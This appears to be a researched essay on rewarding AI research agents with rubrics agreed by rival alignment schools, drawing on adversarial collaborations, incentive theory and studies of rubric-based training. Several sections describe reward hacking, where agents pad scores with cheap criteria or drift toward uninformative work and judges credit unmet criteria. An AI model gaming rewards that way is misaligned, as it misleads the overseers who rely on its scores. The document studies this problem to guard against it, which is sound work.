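# Using evaluation criteria agreed by rival alignment schools to reward AI research agents

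## What is a jointly agreed rubric, and why use one to reward AI research?

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a piece of work. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and AI developers now train language models with them. A joint rubric is one that rival groups of researchers have written together and finalized before anyone scores any work.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes AI alignment as the technical problem of keeping highly capable systems' objectives and behaviour acceptably compatible with human values, even under worst-case conditions. Rival schools of alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is and what would count as progress on it. AI agents (language models that plan, run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision) have begun to do alignment research, and the people who run them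 need a way to judge which results are better. The rival schools could agree on a rubric for scoring the results and use it to reward the agents.

### How a reward improves a research agent

A reward is a number that training, or an agent's own search, is meant to raise. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for the same task, a scorer gives each one a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the work on rubrics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each output with the others in its group, so an output is reinforced only if it scores well relative to the model's other attempts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual objective, which also subtracts a penalty for drifting far from the original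 model.

An agent can also improve its results without any change to its weights. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set five agents to work in parallel on one fault at a time, such as deception. Each agent read a leaderboard of earlier attempts, proposed a method for training the fault out of a small target model, wrote the method up, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The score went onto the leaderboard, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark (a standard public test), the evaluator computed how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. The researchers also kept a held-out test, which the agents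 never saw and whose scores they did not receive.

That set-up depends on public benchmarks for the fault in question, which much alignment research lacks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Someone trying to make a model more capable can usually measure the capability, change the training and measure again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a deployed model will take a seriously misaligned action, but nobody can safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests or signals inside the network, and judge how informative they are. Bowkis and colleagues class this judgement as a "fuzzy" task, one without clear evaluation criteria, on which reasonable experts may disagree. On the harder fuzzy tasks, people make systematic errors of judgement.

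Researchers disagree about how far this rules out a reward. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates work that people judge by whether a metric went up, work that they judge as normal science (does the hypothesis fit the data, is the mathematics right), and conceptual work, where they can do little except think about it. He puts a lot of alignment research in the second group and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, since people have a good record of judging normal science. Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic. They point out that even automated red teaming, in which an agent attacks a model to expose its faults, involves deciding which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did.

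The obvious fallback, rewarding whatever human reviewers approve of, trains an agent to produce work that looks right to them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will cluster where those reviewers are least likely to catch them. The choice of reviewers also matters a good deal.

### What rival schools count as progress

A school is a group of alignment researchers who share assumptions about what the problem is and what counts as progress on it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* maps more than twenty research agendas, many of which have their own theory of change and long-standing critics. Four broad schools are enough to show the disagreement, though many researchers work in more than one.

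Behavioural researchers run experiments on current models, and they count it as progress when they can reproducibly measure some bad behaviour or find a training method that reduces it. Arb Research calls the largest strand of work on improving current models' behaviour "iterative alignment" and estimates that it has more than 500 full-time staff. This strand relies on several assumptions, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice.

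Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. They want to explain a mechanism well enough to predict what happens when someone alters it, and they are less impressed by a fall in bad behaviour whose cause is unknown.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check directly. One method has two AIs debate in front of a judge, and another breaks a task into parts that a person can check. Progress in this field means evidence, or a proof, that a weaker judge reaches correct verdicts on a stronger system's work.

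Researchers in the mathematical school want guarantees or estimates derived from the structure of a system. Winer (2026) describes one version in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, speaking for himself and not for the Alignment Research Center, where he works. He hopes to use facts about the algorithm a model has learned to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically, without needing a single sample in which it fails.

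Consider an invented paper with this abstract:

> We trained three open-weight language models with a new method and measured how often each lied to a user who put it under pressure. Across 1,200 test conversations per model, the average rate of lying fell from 18% to 7%. We registered our analysis before collecting the data, and we release all code and transcripts. The method may not work on larger models.

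A behavioural researcher would probably grade this well because the effect is large, the comparison is clear, and anyone can rerun it. A mathematical researcher would grade it poorly, because the test conversations reveal very little about rare failures. A model that never lied in 1,200 conversations could still, at the usual 95% confidence, lie in as many as one conversation in 400, and the failures that worry mathematical researchers may be far rarer than that. The finding may also stop applying as soon as developers replace the three models.

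Both readers of the invented paper understood it, and the low grade is similar to how a real journal judges papers. The editors of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal that leans towards theory, want each submission to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset were removed. They decline without review most papers on training techniques evaluated mainly by performance, and most tests of how models tend to behave that offer no conceptual advance.

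### The arrangement, step by step

With a joint rubric, the two readers would have to settle their differences before the paper existed. The steps run in this order:

1. The schools negotiate the criteria and the weights. The closest scientific precedent is adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design a study together and agree beforehand what each theory predicts.
2. They fix the result. This is precommitment: they bind themselves to the criteria, and to how a judge will read them, before they see any results. A change to the rubric after scoring has begun is an amendment.
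3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each output meets each criterion. A reference panel of stronger judges, which takes no part in training, can re-score some outputs to check whether the gains are real.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into one reward.
5. The reward goes back to the agent, through training or through its search, and the agent produces more work.

Step 3 works best with small criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion "atomic" if a judge can answer it with yes or no instead of rating a degree. Most criteria are presence criteria, which are met when something appears in the work, but some are absence criteria, which are met when a particular fault does not appear.

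The standard way to combine the verdicts is a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the work meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps $R$ between 0 and 1 and, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, makes scores comparable between rubrics of different lengths. The same paper also tests giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single overall score. That would defeat much of the purpose for rival schools, because the judge would then decide how much each criterion counts, which the schools had already negotiated.

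Suppose the behavioural and mathematical schools have agreed on seven criteria. The invented abstract scores as follows.

| Criterion | Which school wanted it | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the treated model with an untreated one | Behavioural | 3 | 1 |
| Registers the analysis before collecting data | Behavioural | 2 | 1 |
| Releases code and data | Behavioural | 1 | 1 |
| States a limitation | Behavioural | 1 | 1 |
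| Makes no claim beyond the conditions of the test | Both | 2 | 1 |
| States a result that would matter without these particular models | Mathematical | 4 | 0 |
| Estimates the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test | Mathematical | 3 | 0 |

The weights sum to 16 and the abstract earns 9, so $R = 9/16$, or about 0.56. A purely theoretical paper that met only the last three criteria would get the same score, although the two papers would have almost nothing in common. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this property compensation: work that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

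The schools would also have to agree on how to score absence criteria, because this decides how much an agent can earn by attempting very little. A blank page earns 2/16 under the formula above because it makes no excessive claims. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent formula, which gives credit for each fault avoided. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead gives faults negative weights and counts only the positive weights in the denominator, so the blank page would earn zero and the invented abstract 7/14.

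### The attraction and the worry

Under the joint rubric, no school grades alone. If the behavioural school had been the only grader, using the criteria it wanted or shared, it would have given the abstract 9/9. The mathematical school would have given it 2/9 on the same basis. An agent graded only by the behavioural school would have no reason to attempt a general result, and one graded only by the mathematical school would have no reason to run a controlled comparison.

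A joint rubric also prevents any school from changing the standard after seeing a result. Researchers tend to find fault with a test that their favourite method has just failed, sometimes rightly, and precommitment takes that option away from all of them equally. *Position* (2026), a paper on the values that developers should train into AI, makes a related case for fixing a metric before any output exists. It also argues that an evaluator who rewards approval is easier to game than one who checks outcomes, because flattery doesn't change outcomes. A joint rubric has the full benefit of a metric fixed in advance but less of the benefit of checking outcomes, since a judge could settle most of the criteria in the table above from a paper's text without finding out whether its main claim is true.

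A rubric also has practical advantages. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran produced roughly 150 scored methods for a typical fault, far more than people could check by rerunning them. A judge model can apply a rubric to all of them, and its verdicts on separate criteria let each school see where the reward came from.

The worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people or machines optimise it. With an AI agent the usual result is reward hacking, where the agent raises its reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure. In the invented rubric, a sentence that states a limitation adds 1/16, or about 0.06, every time. A result of lasting significance adds 4/16, but only if the attempt succeeds, so at odds of one in fifty an attempt adds 0.005 on average. Optimisation will favour the sentence even if the agent has no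 intention of cheating. Over many rounds the agent could drift towards uninformative work, whose results, whatever they are, would barely change what either school believes. Such work has little expected information gain, a statistical measure of how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty between hypotheses, in bits, and the formula for $R$ does not depend on this measure.

### What exists so far

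As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case in which rival alignment schools write a rubric together, fix it and use it to reward research agents. The parts of this arrangement exist separately. Developers train models on rubrics, but rival schools did not negotiate them. In work by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents did alignment research for a fixed score, but the score came from benchmarks.

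The nearest published rubric for alignment papers is Navaie's, which has eight principles, three scoring levels and seven mechanisms against gaming. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between ratings was good (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Navaie is its only author, and he intends it for venues, funders and laboratories to audit research claims, not for use as a reward. His pilot data suggest that scores depend heavily on how a criterion is worded. Of ten alignment papers that he coded himself, nine discussed their limitations in substance, while the papers in the trial scored close to zero on a stricter principle that calls for structured records of uncertainty and numerical statements of remaining risk. A criterion like "states a limitation" would therefore barely separate one paper from another, although ten papers and one coder give only a rough indication.

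The closest institutional example of a jointly agreed rubric is the Alignment Journal, which opened for submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026). It accepts papers on three written criteria: correctness, insight and value. Its senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for provable guarantees for safe agents, Daniel Murfet, who works on interpretability, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies how to make AI systems act on their users' goals. For now, the full senior board decides editorial policy by consensus, so people with quite different approaches share control of a written standard.

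The standard differs from a joint rubric, though. To meet the value criterion, a paper should be the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers, so one school's enthusiasm can be enough, and reviewers don't calculate a weighted sum. Paid human reviewers assess the papers, and the Alignment Journal publishes a review summary with each one. The editors can also revise their rules, a freedom that schools bound to a fixed rubric would have given up. In their early plans, for example, the founders described paying reviewers as an experiment that they would modify or scrap if they saw perverse effects.

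## What can rivals agree on in advance, and what does their agreement leave out?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have sometimes agreed on tests with their rivals, in what are called adversarial collaborations. These collaborations tested theories and didn't produce rubrics for grading papers, but the negotiation was similar in that each side had to accept, before seeing any data, a standard that its own theory might fail.

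### Kahneman and Hertwig's dispute

An early case was a dispute between the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, which Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) describe in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed people were judging how closely Linda resembled a stereotype.

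Later versions asked how many women like Linda fit each description. Hertwig suspected that some participants took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought would remove both the ambiguity and the error. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers, a neutral arbiter, collected the data.

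The error remained in the first experiment. Hertwig and Kahneman had agreed that each could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig removed a filler question about an unrelated group, and the error disappeared with his wording but not with the plain "and". Kahneman added five filler items, and the error returned with both wordings. Nobody had expected the filler items to matter, and the two men still disagreed about why they did. A 2021 replication found no support for Hertwig's explanation. FORRT's entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists that replication as mixed.

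Mellers and colleagues advise future adversaries to record their predictions with the arbiter, to look for results that would change their minds, and to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. The last piece of advice is hard to follow with a fixed rubric, because if the schools have overlooked something as important as the filler items, they will have no second experiment to add it to.

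### The Cogitate Consortium's test

The Cogitate Consortium ran a much larger test of two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this network. Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find this network mainly at the back of the brain.

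Working with neutral researchers, supporters of both theories agreed on three predictions, the criteria for passing and failing each one, the weight each would carry, and how they would interpret the possible results. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. When the project began in 2018, researchers described the relevant brain areas loosely, in terms such as a posterior "hot zone". The two sides approved the final list of regions only in June 2022, after the team had begun tuning its methods on part of the data.

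Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. The participants watched for two particular targets, so the team could compare pictures that mattered to the task with pictures that did not. The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with MEG, which detects the brain's magnetic fields and has much finer timing. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

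Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For fMRI and MEG, they developed their methods on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From which areas can researchers decode what a person sees? | Best from the back of the brain, with no gain from adding the prefrontal cortex | From the prefrontal cortex as well | The picture's category from both; its orientation from the back, but mostly not from the prefrontal cortex |
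| How long does the activity last? | At the back, for as long as the picture is visible | In the prefrontal cortex, one burst when the picture appears and another when it goes | Lasting activity at the back, though not for orientation; a prefrontal burst at the start but none at the end |
| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas with areas that respond to faces or objects, throughout | The prefrontal cortex with those same areas, briefly | Neither, on the agreed measure; a measure added later found brief links, which fit GNWT better |

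The missing burst was the worst result for GNWT. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the planned analysis, although the same analysis found it in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The worst result for IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner, but gave each side space to respond and asked readers to weigh the evidence.

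Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi replied that the first two results supported their theory, IIT. They thought the third result, a failure, was quite possibly due to sparse coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also complained that the team had relaxed the agreed rule for choosing electrodes.

Stanislas Dehaene, replying for GNWT, stressed that a prefrontal burst did appear at the start. He suggested that the second burst may have been missing because participants had stopped thinking about the picture before it disappeared. He also pointed out that the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious processing, and *GNW theoretical framework*, a later defence of the theory, repeats this objection.

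Both replies may be right. But the leaders of the two theories had agreed beforehand that this combination of methods was the most conclusive available, and each side criticized it mainly where its own prediction had failed. Committing to the predictions in advance made them hard to deny, but the two sides could still disagree about how much those predictions mattered.

Other researchers doubted whether the agreed predictions were the right ones. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024) calls all three quite peripheral, because they concern particular patterns of brain activity and deriving them from either theory takes many further assumptions. Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, had already run a similar experiment with pictures shown for different durations. They found lasting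 activity at the back of the brain and a short burst at the front, and concluded that the two theories' predictions about duration could both be true. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements, since other theories share some of the tested predictions.

The New York Times (2025) reported that the project also ran into the same aggressive conflicts its organisers had hoped to avoid. After the team presented early results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to treating the theory as a serious candidate, and no pass criterion in the study could have settled whether it was one.

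### When adversarial collaboration is hardest

Cogitate's organisers at least found theorists willing to take part. Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell argued in 2009, during a dispute over research on unconscious bias, that adversarial collaboration is easiest when it is least needed. It goes well when both camps have testable theories, accept the same methods and respect each other. It is least feasible when a field has no clear criteria for proving a view wrong and its researchers disagree about method and have split into hostile camps.

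Such disputes can still lead to a joint test, as one did in their own field. Tetlock's curriculum vitae of October 2025 lists, as in press, an adversarial collaboration on indirect measures of racial attitudes, with both men among the authors. The collaboration came roughly sixteen years after they made the argument.

Alignment research has a mixture of these conditions. Behavioural and interpretability researchers can often agree on how to run an experiment, even if they value the result differently. The behavioural and mathematical schools disagree about method, specifically whether tests on today's models reveal much about the failures that matter. If Tetlock and Mitchell are right, an agreement between those two schools would be more valuable and harder to reach than one between behavioural and interpretability researchers.

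Participants' accounts suggest that adversarial collaboration produces good work but is less successful at changing their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most thought the work was better than their other projects of similar scope, and none thought it was worse. About 34% described some change of belief and 24% described none, while the rest gave more complicated answers. No one said the results had favoured the other side more than their own.

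All 29 came from projects that were published or close to publication, so the survey probably misses the worst experiences. Even so, rival schools shouldn't expect a joint rubric to make them agree about alignment, so it would have to be useful while they still disagreed.

### Judging one study and rewarding thousands of papers

The Cogitate criteria applied to one study, and the volunteers had no stake in whether either theory passed. A reward applies its criteria to thousands of outputs, and the agent producing them changes in response to the scores, so flaws that are tolerable in one study can become serious.

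A theory passed Cogitate's first test if the researchers could decode one pair of categories, such as faces and objects, and the orientation of pictures in one category. Not requiring success with every category was reasonable because nobody was choosing the pictures to get a pass. An agent rewarded under the same rule would learn which category was easiest to decode and keep using it.

Luck also matters more when an agent runs many experiments. Suppose a worthless experiment has a 5% chance of meeting a criterion by accident. An agent that ran 100 independent experiments of this kind would have a 99.4% chance of at least one false pass ($1 - 0.95^{100}$). Training would then reinforce whatever the agent had done in that experiment, including any habit that made false passes more likely.

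People could also use their judgement in the Cogitate study when the plan didn't fit the data. The team kept three patients whose performance fell slightly below the agreed threshold, because this kind of data is so rare. It relaxed the rule for choosing electrodes and added a second measure of synchrony when the first found nothing. It listed these changes, and readers can decide whether they were justified. A judge model that scores thousands of papers will meet many more awkward cases, and nobody will write a discussion section about each one. (Deciding who may change the criteria at that point is a separate problem.)

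Above all, the Cogitate Consortium never had to combine its results into a single number. It agreed on weights for the predictions, but Ferrante and colleagues write that the field urgently needs a formal framework for combining evidence from different tests. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward value, so it could not use three separate results and two dissenting replies. The alignment schools would have to agree in advance on how to combine results into one score, which the consortium left to its readers.

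### Which criteria survive negotiation

Each school can refuse a criterion. It may do so because it can't check whether a paper meets the criterion and would have to trust its rivals' word, or because it expects its own best work to fail. The agreed criteria will therefore tend to be ones that every school can check and expects its own best work to meet. "Releases code and data" easily meets both conditions.

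The criterion "Tells us something about the systems we are worried about" meets neither condition. A behavioural researcher and a mathematical researcher would apply it differently because they disagree about which evidence bears on future systems, and each could expect the other to mark down their work. The easiest compromise is to leave the criterion out. If this happens repeatedly, the joint rubric will cover how carefully the research was done but include little about whether it was worth doing.

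This is an argument about incentives, not an empirical finding. Nobody appears to have recorded what rival alignment schools leave out when they negotiate a rubric, and the evidence from adversarial collaborations is mixed.

Cogitate partly supports the argument. Its organisers tested claims about brain regions because the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly. These claims were easier to check and, according to some critics, less important. The predictions about duration also support the argument, if Vishne and colleagues are right that both theories could pass.

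But the two sides also accepted criteria that they could fail, and both failed some. GNWT's supporters agreed to a specific and risky prediction about what happens when a picture disappears, presumably expecting it to succeed. A school has reason to oppose only the criteria it expects to fail, so an overconfident school can accept a demanding one.

Schools can also trade concessions. The mathematical school might accept a heavy weight on controlled comparisons if the behavioural school accepts a heavy weight on general results. The invented rubric in the previous section is based on such a trade, since 7 of its 16 points are for criteria that only the mathematical school wanted.

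Trading keeps the contested criterion on the list, but a judge still has to decide what counts as a result that "would matter without these particular models". If the schools keep disagreeing about that, they will be tempted to replace the phrase with something easier to verify, such as "states a theorem" or "tests at least three model families". The criterion would then have the same weight in the score but lose most of its original meaning. This seems more likely than open deletion, and it would be harder for outsiders to notice because the rubric would still appear to cover both schools' concerns.

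A small experiment could test the argument. Two schools could each rank the same fifty papers by how much they learned from them, then negotiate a rubric without referring to the rankings. The argument would look much stronger if the rubric's scores predicted only which papers were carefully done. If they predicted both rankings well, the rubric would have captured the contested judgements in some form.

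### What rivals add

Negotiation may not simply weaken a standard, mainly because rivals also insist on checks that a single school would leave out. In *Keep your enemies close*, Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary open-science rules do not stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their favourite theory. An opponent who helps design the study has good reason to object to such definitions.

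Participants report the same benefit. One scholar surveyed by Isch and colleagues valued having to justify choices that another team might see as arbitrary. Arbiters, who could watch both sides, said that the teams working alone would have made different decisions and reached confident, contradictory results. In Kahneman and Hertwig's collaboration, Hertwig proposed the experiment that most surprised Kahneman.

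So negotiation will probably make a rubric stricter about how research is carried out and vaguer about whether it is relevant. Rivals have good reason to add checks on execution, such as suitable controls and honest reporting of failures, because each side wants protection against the other's shortcuts and can usually verify that it has that protection. They have less to gain from insisting on relevance if they can't agree on what is relevant. This might work well for a single study, because the researchers have already chosen a question they consider worth asking, but an agent that chooses its own questions under the rubric doesn't have that judgment to guide it.

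Even careful rivals can leave out something neither of them thought of. Another participant told Isch and colleagues, "We should have measured this (but didn't)."

### The cost of an omitted quality

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when a reward covers only part of a job. They considered a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Stronger rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may put less effort into what the tests leave out, such as encouraging curiosity. In some cases the employer does better to pay a fixed wage.

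Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied a related idea to AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the AI's reward depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all the features. They worked out the conditions under which continuing to optimise any such incomplete reward eventually makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

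A small example shows how a rising score and falling value can go together. An agent has ten units of effort to divide between three qualities of a paper: careful execution, clear reporting and relevance to the problem. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first unit does more good than the fifth. The true value of the paper is the sum of all three:

$$V = \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2} + \sqrt{e_3}, \qquad e_1 + e_2 + e_3 = 10$$

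The joint rubric scores only the first two, because the schools could not agree about relevance:

$$S = \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2}$$

If the agent starts with an equal split, it spends 3.33 units on each quality, which gives a score of 3.65 and a true value of 5.48. The score is highest when the agent spends five units on each of the first two qualities and none on relevance.

| Effort on execution, reporting and relevance | Rubric score | True value |
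|---|---|---|
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The score rises by 22% while the true value falls by 18%. The agent doesn't need to deceive anyone, and both scored qualities really improve.

The middle row shows that most of the loss in true value comes at the end. By the time the agent has made nearly three-quarters of the possible gain in score, the true value has fallen by only 0.23. Gaining the last 0.23 of score lowers the true value by another 0.77. In this example, at least, it would be better to stop optimising early.

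In the model, an incomplete joint rubric can still be better than a rubric from one school. If a single school scored only execution, the agent would put all ten units into execution, and the paper would be worth $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. The paper that scores highest on the joint rubric is worth 4.47. Omissions are a concern in any rubric used as a reward, but a school grading alone would probably leave out more.

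These figures depend on three assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is that total effort stays the same. If the reward also made the agent work harder, the extra effort could make up for the neglect, but the agent would have to put 15 units of effort into the two scored qualities, 50% more than its original total, to match the original value of 5.48.

The second assumption is that effort on one quality does not improve the others. Suppose instead that each unit of effort on execution or reporting also adds a fifth of a unit of relevance, perhaps because careful work tends to expose a badly chosen question. The equal split is then worth 5.81 and the rubric's optimum 5.89, so the harm disappears. Whether effort on the scored qualities also improves the omitted ones is an empirical question, and probably the most important one for deciding how complete a rubric needs to be.

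The third assumption, that the qualities add up, makes the example look too mild, because a paper with no relevance can still be worth 4.47. Multiplying the qualities may be more realistic for research, since a flawless answer to a pointless question is worth very little. The rubric's optimum would then be worth zero.

### Combining two schools' scores

Each school could also score every paper separately, using both its own criteria and the shared ones, and a formula could then combine the scores. This would let a school keep a criterion that its rivals refuse to adopt. The schools would also have to agree on the formula, which has a large effect on what the agent learns to write.

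Take two papers. One school gives the first paper 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, while both give the second paper 0.5.

| Rule | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both papers have the same mean score, so the agent will produce whichever kind is easier. Often it will please one school and ignore the other, because it can easily repeat a method that already works for one school. An agent trained this way could entirely abandon the school that is harder to please while its average reward kept rising.

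If the reward is the lower of the two schools' scores, an agent can raise the reward of a lopsided paper only by improving it by the standards of the school that scored it lower. This rule also gives each school something close to a veto. If one school rarely awards more than 0.3, its scores will decide nearly every reward. Both schools would know this when they negotiated, so each would have a reason to mark harshly.

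The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, falls between the two. For a paper scored at 0.9 and 0.1, raising the lower score by 0.1 adds about 0.124 to the reward, while raising the higher score by 0.1 adds only 0.016. The agent still gains something by improving work that one school already likes, but it gains nearly eight times as much by making the same improvement in the other school's score.

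The geometric mean has another advantage for rivals who don't trust each other. If one school halves all its marks, every paper's geometric mean shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With the ordinary mean, halving the second school's marks would break the tie in the table, giving the lopsided paper 0.475 and the balanced one 0.375. But a school can still veto a paper by giving it zero, as a single failed benchmark could in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's scoring.

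Both the minimum and the geometric mean rank the balanced paper higher, but it isn't obvious that the schools should. A paper that one school finds excellent may do more for the field than one that both find mediocre. The invented abstract from the previous section, which scored 9/9 and 2/9, has a mean of 0.61, a geometric mean of 0.47 and a minimum of 0.22. A purely theoretical paper with the scores reversed would get the same three results.

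If the reward were the minimum of the schools' scores, an agent would do better to abandon both kinds of paper and write something each school half likes. The Alignment Journal's value criterion is closer to taking the maximum, because one school's enthusiasm can satisfy it. The maximum protects specialised work, but as a reward it would let the agent ignore whichever school was harder to please.

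No rule is best for every purpose. If the schools want work that could change both their minds, the geometric mean seems a sensible default, as long as they also set aside some of the agent's effort for papers that only one school values. Setting aside that effort is easy to forget, because the formula doesn't show when specialised work is disappearing.

### Errors that the schools share

All these rules rely on disagreement between schools, so they don't protect against a mistake that every school makes. Suppose confident prose adds 0.1 to both schools' scores without making the research better. A paper that would have earned 0.5 from each school now earns 0.6 from each, and the mean, minimum and geometric mean all rise to 0.6.

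Machine-learning researchers have run into this problem with reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate an output. A single reward model makes errors that training can exploit, so researchers sometimes combine several into an ensemble. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a larger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences, trained several smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised against the smaller ones.

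When the system picked the best of many outputs, using the lowest score in the ensemble practically eliminated the point at which further optimisation made the outputs worse. Penalising disagreement between the models also worked. Both methods lower the score of an output that only some of the models rate highly, just as taking the lowest score across schools does for a paper that only one school rates highly.

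Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found the limit of this approach in *Helping or Herding?*, which compared ensembles of reward models that had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text) with ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage. Separate pretraining worked better, and both kinds usually beat a single reward model. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made the same error. In one task they all tended to favour answers formatted as lists, so training produced more lists, and there was no disagreement among the members to reveal the error.

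A standard formula shows how little extra scorers can help in this situation. If $n$ scorers each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scorers' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the schools' errors have a correlation of 0.6, using two schools instead of one reduces the variance by only 20%, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by no more than 40%. The formula also assumes that errors arise by chance. Training an agent on the scores will make the errors worse than the formula predicts, because the agent is rewarded for finding whatever raises all the scores.

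Two schools that have argued for years may share fewer errors than two reward models trained on similar text. But in this arrangement, a single judge model would probably apply both schools' criteria. If it believed a false claim in a paper's methods section, it could award points for that claim under both sets of criteria. A separate judge for each school would help only if the two judges were wrong about different papers.

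The same is true of adding a third school. A third school helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first two, and it is most likely to do so if its assumptions differ most from theirs. By Tetlock and Mitchell's argument, such a school will also be the hardest to agree with on any criteria.

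## What happens to quality when a model is trained on a fixed rubric?

Several teams have trained models on real rubrics and then used other judges or human experts to check whether the models' work improved. Most of the tasks were medical or scientific questions that a model can answer in a few paragraphs.

The most detailed diagnosis is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 scientific ones, each with its own list of weighted criteria. In each field, they did one run with a cheap, fairly weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models served as the reference panel.

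A rising reward can hide two failures. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

### Credit for unmet criteria

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just started to give credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

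$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. $J$ is 0 if even one panel member accepts the criterion, so the rate probably understates the problem.

With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were falsely credited rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures cover new credit only, so although most of the new credit late in the weak judge's medical run was false, they don't show that two-thirds of all credit was false.

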